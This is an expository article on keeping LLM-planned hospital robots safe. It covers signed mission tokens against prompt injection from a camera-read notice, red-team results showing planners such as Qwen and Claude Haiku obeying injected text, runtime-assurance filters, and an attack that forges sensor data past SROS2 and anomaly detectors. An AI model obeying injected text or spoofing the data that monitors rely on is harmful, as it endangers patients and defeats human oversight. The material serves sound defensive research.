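| Field | Value for the delivery |
|---|---|
| Mission identifier, version and nonce | Delivery 2041, version 1, and a random number used only once |
| Robot identifier | The one delivery robot that may carry out the mission |
| Issuer | The nurse who confirmed the request |
| Task | The original sentence, for people to read |
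| Actions | Drive, pick up, carry, hand over, use the obstacle sensors |
| Objects | Package P1 |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 |
| Limits | At most 0.8 meters per second |
| Guards | The medicine compartment is locked while the robot drives |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Risk policy | How many people must approve which kinds of action |

Let *M* be this mission. The compiler writes it in a canonical encoding, in which the same mission always produces the same bytes, puts a fixed tag in front and computes a hash *H* of the result. The operator's secret key then produces the signature:

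σ = Sign(*H*(tag ‖ Encode(*M*)))

The tag prevents a signature made for another purpose from passing as approval of a mission. The mission, the signature and the operator's certificate form the mission token.

The planner must not be able to use the signing key. If it could, injected text could lead to a new signed mission. The confirmation screen needs the same protection, because a compiler that displayed Station 101 while signing a mission for Station 103 would defeat the scheme. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore include the compiler in the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The base also includes the gate, its clock, its record of missions and the software that estimates the robot's position.

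### Labeling where each value came from

Every value that reaches the planner or the gate also gets one of eight provenance labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. For each field *f*, a policy defines AllowedSrc(*f*), the sources that may set it. Only an operator or a supervisor may set the destination, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's current position. The planner can use text from the camera as information about the corridor, but that text cannot change any mission field.

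A label records where a value entered the system, not whether it is true. The notice keeps the label "camera" even if Station 101 really is closed. Labeling each value separately is more precise than giving the whole prompt one trust score, because a prompt may contain the nurse's request, the notice and the model's own earlier comments.

These labels are hardest to maintain inside the planner. Once a model has processed the request and the notice together, a conventional program cannot reliably determine which of them a word in the plan came from. AuthGuard-R can protect the destination without this information because the gate compares the plan with the permitted destinations in the signed token.

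### Checking a proposed action

A program called the normalizer first converts each proposed action into a fixed set of fields, including the action type, object, start, destination, numeric parameters and tool. It does not infer values that are missing or ambiguous, but it can request clarification.

The gate then evaluates the authorization predicate, a statement that is either true or false for mission *M*, action *a*, state *s* and time *t*:

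Auth(*M*, *a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ *C*<sub>*m*</sub>

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed check is enough for a refusal. The checks confirm that the robot is the right one, that the mission is active and unexpired, and that it allows this type of action and this tool. They also compare the object and places with the signed lists, compare the numbers with their limits, test the guards, and confirm that each protected field came from a permitted source. An operator who would accept either of two corridors can sign both in advance, but the planner cannot add a third. Each refusal includes a reason code, such as "expired", to help staff see what went wrong.

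Message-level protection does not stop a replay in which the planner requests a finished delivery again in a fresh message. AuthGuard-R prevents this with a registry that records whether each mission is issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. Once the robot has handed over P1, the registry marks the mission as completed, and the gate blocks any further action under it. The registry can also mark single steps as used, so that the robot can unlock its compartment only once. Restoring the registry from an old backup defeats this protection because completed missions become active again. A counter that can only increase, or a copy of the registry on another machine, would reveal the change.

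The token names one robot, and the gate compares that name with an identity stored securely on the robot. A name received over the network would not be enough, since an attacker could rewrite it. Without this check, someone could use a token for a small delivery robot on an industrial arm that accepts the same commands but can lift far more.

**Extra approvals.** The gate assigns each action a risk score *ρ*(*a*, *s*), based on factors such as the region, the force and the effect on privacy. An action below a first threshold needs one person's authorization, an action between the first and second thresholds needs approval from two people, and an action above the second needs *t* approvals from a group of *n* people. Driving along the public corridor might need only the nurse's approval, while entering a restricted room might also need a supervisor's. Each extra approval covers one action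 under one version of the mission and soon expires, so permission to enter one restricted room does not cover the others.

An action that passes all these checks still has to pass a separate safety gate before it reaches the controller.

### The notice and a genuine update

Suppose the planner reads the notice at 14:12 and proposes navigate(nurse_station_103). The robot's identity matches, the mission is active, driving is allowed and the speed is within its limit, but the destination is not on the signed list, so the gate rejects the action. The robot can then stop and ask the nurse what to do.

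The nurse calls the ward and learns that Station 101 really has closed. She confirms a new mission, and the compiler issues version 2 with Station 103 as the destination, a fresh nonce and a new signature. The registry marks version 1 as superseded. When the planner proposes the drive to Station 103 again, the gate accepts it. If the planner then proposed Station 101 again, the gate would refuse it.

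The notice could still mislead the nurse, who might sign the update without calling anyone. AuthGuard-R would then enforce the wrong destination, because it ensures only that a person with authority makes the change, not that the person checks the facts.

### What the experiments found

Chepuri and Srivastava built MissionPAIR to search for injected text that hijacks a mission while the plan remains executable and physically safe. A conventional program decides whether each attack has succeeded. One version uses fixed templates that become more insistent over at most three rounds. The adaptive version uses a second language model to rewrite the injection based on the planner's last response.

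They ran each version ten times for each of six kinds of mission change on each of two planners, for a total of 240 trials. The table breaks down the 109 unauthorized proposals from these trials.

| What the injected text tried to change | Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The destination or goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
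| The tools or sensors in use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| The mission, by posing as an official update | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The permitted area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A limit such as speed or force | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 (18%) | 12 (20%) | 50 (83%) | 36 (60%) |

The gate rejected all 109. Nearly all the fixed attempts against Claude failed, except those that changed the object, which worked every time. A hospital that tested only changes of destination might have concluded that this planner was safe. Against Qwen, the adaptive attacks were less effective than the fixed ones, though more elaborate.

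A separate test used eleven hand-built attacks that were physically safe by design, including replayed missions, a token for another robot and missing approvals. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven. With the authorization gate added, the system rejected all eleven and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

This preliminary study used no robot, and the researchers designed both the attacks and the gate. The test software supplied the provenance labels, which a real robot would have to produce from its own cameras and programs. The study included seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate how often the gate would block real work.

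The robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but during development the mission did not include that condition. When a planner proposed the return, the gate accepted it because the mission as written allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that an attacker who fully controls the planner is very unlikely to get an unauthorized action past the gate. Their main result bounds the attacker's chance of success:

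Adv<sub>auth</sub> ≤ Adv<sub>forge</sub> + Adv<sub>collision</sub>

The first term on the right is the chance of forging a signature, and the second is the chance of finding two different missions with the same hash. Both are negligible for well-chosen modern signature schemes and hash functions. An attacker could also exploit an error in the program that compares actions with the mission, but the proof assumes this program is correct.

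The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the trusted computing base works correctly. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, the gate may approve a handover at Station 101 while the robot is actually at Station 103. If the normalizer represents two different commands as the same action, the gate may approve one and the robot may perform the other. The guarantee does not cover stolen signing keys or authorized operators who sign harmful missions.

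The cryptography is therefore unlikely to be the weakest part. A hospital would do better to focus its testing on the compiler, the normalizer and the robot's localization.

### What carries over from software agents

Developers of software agents, which send email or make payments, have faced the same problem for longer. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

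For the delivery, the first model would write the steps from the nurse's request without receiving the notice. The second model would read the camera's text but could return only what the program asked for, such as whether the corridor is blocked. The notice could make that answer wrong, but it could not add Station 103 to the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), describes simpler variants, including one in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads anything untrusted. This suits a delivery whose steps rarely change, because the conventional software below the planner handles obstacle avoidance.

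A capability token is an unforgeable permission for one specific thing, unlike a login, which allows everything the user may do. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues one for each tool call. In its banking example, a token permits one payment within 30 seconds, and the gate refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, no attack succeeded on two benchmarks containing about 2,000 attacked tasks in total, though each was run only once. On the hospital robot, the gate could issue a similar token to unlock the medicine compartment once, and only at Station 101.

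Robots could also use these tokens to share authority. An agent in AGENTCAP can pass on a permission for the same action and resource, but never with a longer lifetime or more uses than its own. Fleets could benefit from this rule. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated several household robots, with a single model call that chose actions for all of them. Text injected into one robot's observations also affected the others. Separate calls for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study used one small model and ran each attack condition only five times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Separate tokens would at least prevent a misled robot from using another robot's permissions.

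A payment program can refuse any recipient that comes from untrusted text, but a robot arm has to reach for P1 wherever the camera finds it, so camera data has to determine some values. A sensible policy would let that data set the grasp position within the pharmacy shelf, but not the destination or the package's identity. A robot may also be halfway down the corridor when its token expires at 14:30, so it needs permission to go somewhere safe after that.

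Neither kind of token prevents misuse within its limits. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested an external monitor for software agents that delete files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no agent removed a file outside its token's scope. But when an intermediary with a valid token requested deletions within that scope, the deletions went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. Similarly, a robot's planner could send it to Station 101, as authorized, but have it hand P1 to a visitor. A narrower mission can help, for example by requiring a staff badge scan before the handover.

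### Requests that nobody can fully specify

A nurse can easily write a medicine delivery as a list of objects and places, but not "tidy the ward kitchen", because the nurse does not know what is in the kitchen. The compiler could prompt the nurse about every object, which would take longer than tidying. It could allow the robot to move anything in the room, which would authorize almost any mistake. Or it could use a category such as "dirty dishes", but the robot would then have to classify objects from camera images. An attacker who can influence that classification, perhaps by putting a label on a medicine cup, controls part of the mission. Signed missions therefore protect routine jobs best, and open-ended jobs depend more on limits such as a list of objects the robot must not touch.

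Other tasks depend on information the robot finds along the way, including signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of knowing which signs to follow "trust boundary confusion." A sign telling a vehicle to turn right may steer it around a roadblock or off a cliff. When they tested seven models, agents either missed useful signs or obeyed harmful ones, and six existing defenses discarded too many useful signs. Their system separates perception from decision-making and assesses how reliable each sign is. They report that it kept more than 95 percent of helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent. That rate may be acceptable for signs that only advise the planner, but it is too high for signs that can change where a robot delivers medicine.

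Removing all text from the image stopped every attack in Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, but they note that it may impair tasks that require reading labels. The delivery robot, for example, would be unable to read the label on P1.

Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring authentication for outside instructions works only in closed settings, such as a household with known members. On a public street, a road worker with a handwritten sign has no key the vehicle could check. Hospitals are more like closed settings, since staff have logins and the robot can wait for an answer. But hospitals also have wet floors, spills and temporary barriers, and the people who put up warnings about them will not sign those warnings digitally.

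A one-way rule handles many of these cases. An unauthenticated sign may make the robot do less than its mission allows, but never more. A "wet floor" sign can make it slow down or take another approved corridor, and a "closed" sign can make it wait, but neither can send it to a new destination. The drawback is that anyone with a printer can delay a delivery. The rule also needs care when the nurse signs a fallback, such as "Station 103 if Station 101 is closed". If the robot uses its camera to determine whether Station 101 is closed, a posted notice can again control the destination. The robot should instead get that information from a source the hospital trusts, such as its scheduling system.

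### Approvals that people stop reading

Every confirmation takes some of a nurse's attention. On a ward with 100 deliveries a day, staff would confirm 100 missions, nearly all of them correct. They would tend to start tapping "approve" without reading, and a mission with the wrong destination would then get a valid signature. Adding a second approver helps less than expected if each assumes the other has checked. Chepuri and Srivastava did not test their design with staff. The small user study they suggest would measure how long approvals take, not how carefully people read them.

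The most effective remedy is probably to ask people for confirmation less often. In AuthGuard-R, a hospital task-management service can issue missions, so a routine delivery that matches an existing pharmacy order would not need a separate confirmation. People would approve only exceptions, such as a changed destination or a restricted room. The service would then need strong protection, since whoever controls it can issue missions.

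For those exceptions, the screen should show what has changed and where the new value came from. A nurse who reads "Change destination from Station 101 to Station 103? Source: a notice read by the robot's camera" has a reason to call the ward first, whereas "Approve updated delivery?" makes it easy to approve without checking.

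## Physical limits enforced below the model

A robot on a correctly signed mission can still run into a patient. Preventing this is the job of conventional software and hardware close to the motors, which compare each command with the robot's measured surroundings many times a second. This check does not require any information about the planner's intent.

### A speed limit that depends on clearance

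Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a parked trolley 0.5 meters away and receives a request to drive at 1.5 meters per second. A limiter below the planner can calculate the highest admissible speed *v* from four numbers:

- the clearance, *d* = 0.5 m
- the margin the robot must keep, *m* = 0.2 m
- the reaction time before the brakes act, *τ* = 0.2 s
- the braking deceleration, *a* = 2 m/s²

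The robot travels *vτ* before it starts to brake and another *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. Both distances have to fit into the space in front of the margin:

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d* − *m*

With these numbers, the condition is 0.2*v* + 0.25*v*² ≤ 0.3, and the highest speed that satisfies it is

*v*<sub>max</sub> = −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*a*(*d* − *m*)) ≈ 0.77 m/s

The limiter therefore cuts the request to about half, whatever the planner outputs. At 1.5 meters per second, the robot would need 0.86 meters to stop and would hit the trolley at about 1.2 meters per second. Even the 0.8 meters per second that the nurse's mission permits is slightly too fast here, so the lower of the two limits applies. The limit falls as the robot gets closer and reaches zero at 0.2 meters from the trolley.

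The calculated speed limit is only as accurate as the four numbers behind it. If a wet floor halves the braking deceleration, the true limit is 0.6 meters per second. A robot that still drove at 0.77 would stop about 5 centimeters from the trolley instead of 20. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a patient walks toward the robot at 1 meter per second, the highest speed that keeps the margin drops to about 0.14. A designer therefore has to choose a worst case for the floor, the load and the people, and accept that the robot will often drive more slowly than it needs to.

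### Switching before recovery becomes impossible

The speed limit is a small example of an approach that Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has an advanced controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the machine.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses the button. A language model that plans for a robot is in a similar position to the patient.

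Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might take the machine to a state the fallback could not handle, and allows every other command. It does not have to determine whether a command is the right one, which it usually cannot do.

Applying this rule requires distinguishing states that are harmless now from states the machine can still recover from. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The delivery robot would be in the same situation if it were moving at 1.5 meters per second half a meter from the trolley.

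Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the robot inside *R*. The monitor has to hand control to the fallback before the robot leaves *R*, but it checks only once per time step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink *R* by the furthest the state could move in one step and switch as soon as the robot leaves the smaller set. At 1 meter per second with a check every 50 milliseconds, clearance can shrink by 5 centimeters between checks, so the margin has to be at least 5 centimeters.

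In runtime assurance, a monitor lets an unverified controller run only while a verified fallback could still keep the system safe. The unverified controller may be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Boeing 777 uses a related design. According to Sha, it has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the 747's control laws, and the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

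The guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback running correctly and on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either ends the protection. *S3A* (2012) runs both on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, separate from the processor that runs the complex controller. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, can provide some of this separation without a second chip.

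A mechanical fault can also invalidate the design. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how a machine moves, so a fallback verified for the intact machine may no longer work. On the delivery robot, worn brakes would make *R* smaller than the one the monitor uses.

Verifying the fallback in advance is often the hardest part. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In the paper's case study of F-16 groups, the aircraft avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

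### Predicting where the robot could end up

A reachability check calculates every state the robot could enter from its present one, allowing for uncertainty about its position, its motion and the surroundings. If any of those states is unsafe or one the robot could not recover from, the monitor rejects the command. The calculation must include too many states rather than too few, and the excess grows with each step predicted, so the monitor may reject harmless commands. Calculations that include fewer extra states are usually too slow to run on the robot.

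In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation at the design stage. Their wheeled robot, intended for tasks such as parcel delivery, has to stay within 1 meter of its path. For each combination of sideways error and heading error, they calculated in advance whether a simple path-following program, used as the fallback, would bring the robot back without crossing that limit. This calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one configuration. While the robot is driving, a monitor predicts the state that a proposed command will lead to and looks up whether the fallback could recover from there, given the curve ahead.

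The researchers first tested the monitor in a simulation that used the same equations of motion as the calculation. They reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep every run within 1 meter, but the same setting failed on the physical robot. The table combines the results for three circular paths and three choices of fallback.

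| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1-meter limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot needed more time to recover than the proof had allowed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model does not hold when the machine deviates significantly from that model. Predicting further ahead solved the problem in these tests, but the researchers found the setting by trial and did not prove that it works. If the interventions were independent, zero violations in 70 interventions would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 4 percent.

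In another test, a neural network trained to copy a human driver controlled the robot on an urban track, with the monitor predicting 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 meters of its path. Because this was a small network that issued driving commands, the test does not show how often a language model's plans would trigger the fallback. But the monitor uses only the robot's state and the proposed command, so it would check commands that came from a planner in the same way.

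The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is fast enough for driving with a 50-millisecond control cycle. A motor loop that runs a thousand times a second has only one millisecond per cycle, less than the slowest decisions take, so the monitor has to sit above that loop.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

When a Simplex monitor intervenes, the main controller loses all control. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It assigns each state *x* a safety margin *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

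d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls as the margin does. At *h* = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state remains in one.

To see the effect in the trolley example, assume that the robot can change speed instantly, and let *h* = *d* − *m*, which starts at 0.3 meters. Driving toward the trolley at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second the limit is initially 0.3 meters per second, and with *α* = 2 it is 0.6. A robot that always drives at the limit has a margin of 0.3*e*<sup>−*αt*</sup> after *t* seconds, which never reaches zero. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar parameter for controllers that work in steps. At one end of its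 range the filter intervenes early and gently, and at the other it only prevents the next step from leaving the safe set.

A careless choice can make the filter useless. With *α* = 5, it would approve the full 1.5 meters per second. Slowing down in time would then require a deceleration of *α*²*h*, or 7.5 m/s², and the robot's brakes provide 2. The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) rules this out, because *h* qualifies only if every state has at least one command that satisfies the condition and that the motors can carry out. A margin that includes the stopping distance meets this requirement for a stationary obstacle:

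*h* = *d* − *m* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*)

It is non-negative exactly when the earlier speed condition holds. While the robot is approaching the trolley from a safe state, full braking always satisfies the filter.

Let *u*<sub>nom</sub> be the requested command and *U* the set of commands the motors can perform. The filter sends on

*u*\* = the *u* in *U* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*<sub>nom</sub>‖² while satisfying d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

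If the request already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it chooses the closest permitted command. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a margin that also depends on time, to account for moving obstacles, and shows that this command can be computed with a direct formula, so a robot with a slow processor doesn't need to run an optimization program in its control loop.

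"Closest" here means closest in motion, regardless of the mission, so a filter that can steer as well as brake might guide the robot around the trolley and through the open door of a private office. The designer should include the boundaries of the permitted area among the filter's conditions, or limit the filter to braking.

A filtered robot can also get stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter does not generally preserve the original controller's ability to reach its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies the unwanted resting points and endless loops that can result. If the trolley stands between the robot and Station 101, the controller may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps reducing it to zero, so the robot stays safe but P1 does not arrive. A timer that detects the lack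 of progress can trigger a request to the planner for another route.

Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex over barrier functions partly because small changes near the boundary can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. They also point out that several conditions may conflict. With a trolley in front and a patient close behind, there may be no command that satisfies them all, so the robot needs a fallback even with barrier functions. Finding a valid *h* for a complicated robot with limited motors remains an open problem. A speed limiter and a simple stopping routine may be enough for a slow delivery robot with good brakes, while an arm working beside people benefits more from the gradual corrections of barrier functions.

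### Changing the planner without repeating the proof

With runtime assurance, the safety guarantee comes from the filter, so the hospital should be able to install a new language-model planner without proving the robot's safety again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft with proofs but no experiments, works out when this is true. The paper allows the generator, its term for whatever proposes actions, to retry, to change during the mission and even to attack the filter.

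One common kind of check fails immediately. Suppose a check examines each proposal separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. A planner that proposes another unsafe action after every refusal gets one accepted within *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*k*</sup>

if the errors are independent. That is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50, without any malicious intent. The inflation disappears if the check always makes the same mistake on all the proposals, but a designer can seldom count on that. A language model used as a judge of plans has this weakness, so its measured error rate for single plans does not carry over to a planner that keeps trying.

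In Wan and colleagues' solution, the gate calculates the whole set of currently safe actions from its own measurements and accepts only actions in that set. Near the trolley, the set contains speeds from 0 to 0.77 meters per second, so the gate rejects a request for 1.5 meters per second no matter how often the planner repeats it. The relevant error is now the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The paper proves that keeping this chance low is necessary and sufficient for limiting how often an unsafe proposal gets through, regardless of the generator.

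For the whole mission to be safe, the generator must also have no other route to the motors, and the fallback must be certified in advance. Under these conditions,

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> + *η*

Γ is the chance that the robot's true state ever lies outside the range the gate has estimated. Each *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of an error in calculating the safe set at step *t*, and *η* is the remaining risk in the fallback's certificate. A deterministic calculation that respects the estimated range makes every *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> zero. The bound on violations does not depend on the planner's quality, though a poor planner causes more refusals and more use of the fallback, so deliveries suffer.

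Despite the proof, this protection can fail in practice in several ways. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence lets an attacker bypass the gate, because a manipulated planner can always report high confidence. Γ is also easy to underestimate. If the gate estimates 13 independent quantities, each with a 95 percent interval, all 13 intervals are correct only 51 percent of the time. The theory also covers only a single gate on the path to the motors, so a robot with separate gates for its wheels and arm would need a more complicated analysis.

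The paper's second theorem concerns situations the sensors cannot tell apart. Let *r* be the chance that the gate's set contains an unsafe action in the dangerous situation, *β* the chance that the gate withholds a particular useful action in the harmless one, and *δ* a measure of how well the available observations distinguish the two, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinct. If that action is safe in one situation and unsafe in the other, then

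*r* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If a laser scanner produces the same readings for an open doorway and a closed glass door, then *δ* = 0, and a gate that lets the robot through the open doorway 95 percent of the time will also approve driving into the glass at least 95 percent of the time. A better planner or gate cannot change that. The designer can mark glass doors on the map and keep the robot away from them, or permit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as stopping short of the threshold. If no proposed action is safe in both cases, the robot has to use its fallback. Adding a sensor that detects glass would raise *δ* and allow the gate to distinguish the two cases.

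The guarantee therefore covers changes to the planner but not to anything the gate relies on. A hospital can keep its proof when it replaces the language model, but has to re-examine it after replacing the scanner, fitting heavier wheels or having the floors polished.

### Limits outside the main computer

The filters described so far are programs that may run on the same computer as the planner. Other industries avoid this. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. Industrial robots commonly have a safety controller, a small dedicated computer with tested components, that can stop the drives without relying on the main computer.

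| Function | How it works | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed monitoring | Sensors on the wheels or joints report to the safety controller, which stops the drives above a set speed | A collision at a permitted speed |
| Separation monitoring | A scanner measures the distance to people, and the robot slows or stops as they approach | Contact with someone outside the scanner's view |
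| Force and torque limits | The drives stop when a joint pushes harder than allowed | Injury from a sharp or hot object, or from the first impact |
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button that acts on the drives directly | Harm that occurs before anyone presses it |

Under a torque limit, the force a joint can exert depends on the distance from the joint. A joint limited to 30 newton-meters can push with 50 newtons at a point 0.6 meters away, but with 150 newtons at 0.2 meters. A hand caught near the joint is therefore in more danger than one at the gripper. The designer has to calculate for the worst position or measure the contact force. A very low torque limit is not always possible, because the arm needs torque to lift its own weight and the package.

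These functions protect against a misled planner only if the planner cannot change their settings. Someone with physical access and separate credentials should set the limits, and no ROS 2 parameter or service should be able to raise them. The planner's software may request a lower speed at any time.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a low-cost system of this kind for robots that work near people. Two identical single-board computers each process camera images, locate people and issue their own safety signal. A language model helps only at the design stage, by extracting the relevant quantities from the text of a safety standard, and engineers have to verify the result. During operation, a fixed rule decides whether the distance *D* to a person is sufficient:

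*D* ≥ *v*<sub>max</sub>*T* + 1.5*b*

Here *v*<sub>max</sub> is the highest speed at which the robot and the person can approach each other, *T* is the time from camera image to safety signal, and *b* is the robot's longest braking distance. If someone comes closer than the minimum distance, the robot makes a controlled stop. It slows down in a warning zone beyond that distance and may run at full speed farther away. Each board keeps only the newest camera image, so it does not base decisions on a backlog of old ones.

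Over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes, *T* averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 57.66 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels about 6 centimeters. When the researchers introduced faults, the system detected a stalled AI processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38. Detecting a sensor fault took about 2 seconds because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. Restarting a board took around 40 seconds, during which the other board continued to monitor the area.

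The design is meant to meet Category 3 and Performance Level d of ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Category 3 requires that a single fault does not disable the safety function, and level d is the second highest of five reliability levels. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe a "practical implementation path" toward these requirements but do not claim certification.

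Their measurements show how quickly the system responds to a person it has detected, but not how often it fails to detect one. Both boards have the same hardware and use the same kind of detector, so both could miss a patient in an unusual posture. Having two boards therefore protects against a broken component, but much less against a detection error they share. A conventional laser scanner alongside the cameras would fail in different circumstances.

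### Harm that depends on meaning

Suppose the robot picks up P2 instead of P1, and the two boxes have the same size and weight. The margin *h*(*x*) has the same value for both, as would any safety check that ignores the mission, so the robot carries the wrong medicine to Station 101 at a safe speed.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use language models. They explain that it needs support from other safeguards because safety requirements concern objects and their relations, while sensors deliver pixels and distances, and the connection between the two is often incomplete in open environments.

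A designer can express some hazards that depend on what an object is as geometric limits. If a perception program identifies the object in the gripper as a scalpel, the filter can require a greater distance from people. If it identifies an open cup of hot tea, the filter can limit how far the gripper tilts. The filter's calculation is as reliable as before, but the protection now depends on the label, which a misleading camera image can change.

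No such translation exists for the medicine. Whether P2 is harmful depends on the patient and the prescription, and the barcode check and the signed mission can use the hospital's records of both. A physical filter also cannot detect that a patient urgently needs P1, so it classifies a robot waiting in the corridor as safe for as long as it waits.

### False reports of the robot's own state

Every physical limit depends on a measurement. If the speed limiter receives a clearance of 2 meters when the trolley is half a meter away, it calculates a maximum of 2.3 meters per second and approves the requested 1.5. The robot then crashes into the trolley, even though the limiter applied its formula correctly.

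Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, show that authentication does not prevent such false reports. The attacker places malicious code in a third-party package that the victim installs on the robot's computer. The code has only the privileges of an ordinary program, and the attacker has stolen no keys. It changes messages before SROS2 protects them, so the middleware authenticates and encrypts the false data.

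In tests on a Franka robot arm, the attackers took over a pick-and-place task. The arm performed unauthorized movements while the operator's display showed the expected ones. The attack worked in all 100 runs without SROS2 and all 100 runs with it. The false data added less than 3 milliseconds of delay, and messages were 33 milliseconds apart, so a check for late messages would probably not have caught it.

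The researchers also tried to detect the deception from the data alone.

| What the detector checked | Runs in which the attack escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Whether positions, speeds and forces stayed within normal limits | 98% |
| Whether the reported speed matched the change in position | 100% |
| Whether the joints moved together as on a real arm | 95% |
| Whether the data changed over time as real data does | 87% |

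The false data looked physically plausible because it came from a realistic simulation of the arm doing its proper task. The attackers could also replace a camera image of the finished task with a false one, but they did not try to forge live video from several cameras.

The monitors in these experiments had no trusted sensor of their own. Shen and colleagues did not attack a safety filter or a separate safety controller, but a filter that gets its positions from the same ROS 2 messages would have the same weakness. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the true state would lie outside the estimated range, and the bound would no longer protect against unsafe actions.

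Shen and colleagues recommend that a trusted component at the sensor sign each measurement together with a counter that only increases, so that malicious code on the main computer cannot forge or replay measurements. Signing does not help if someone covers the scanner or moves it out of alignment, because the component would then sign a wrong measurement. Comparing readings from two different kinds of sensor may reveal the error.

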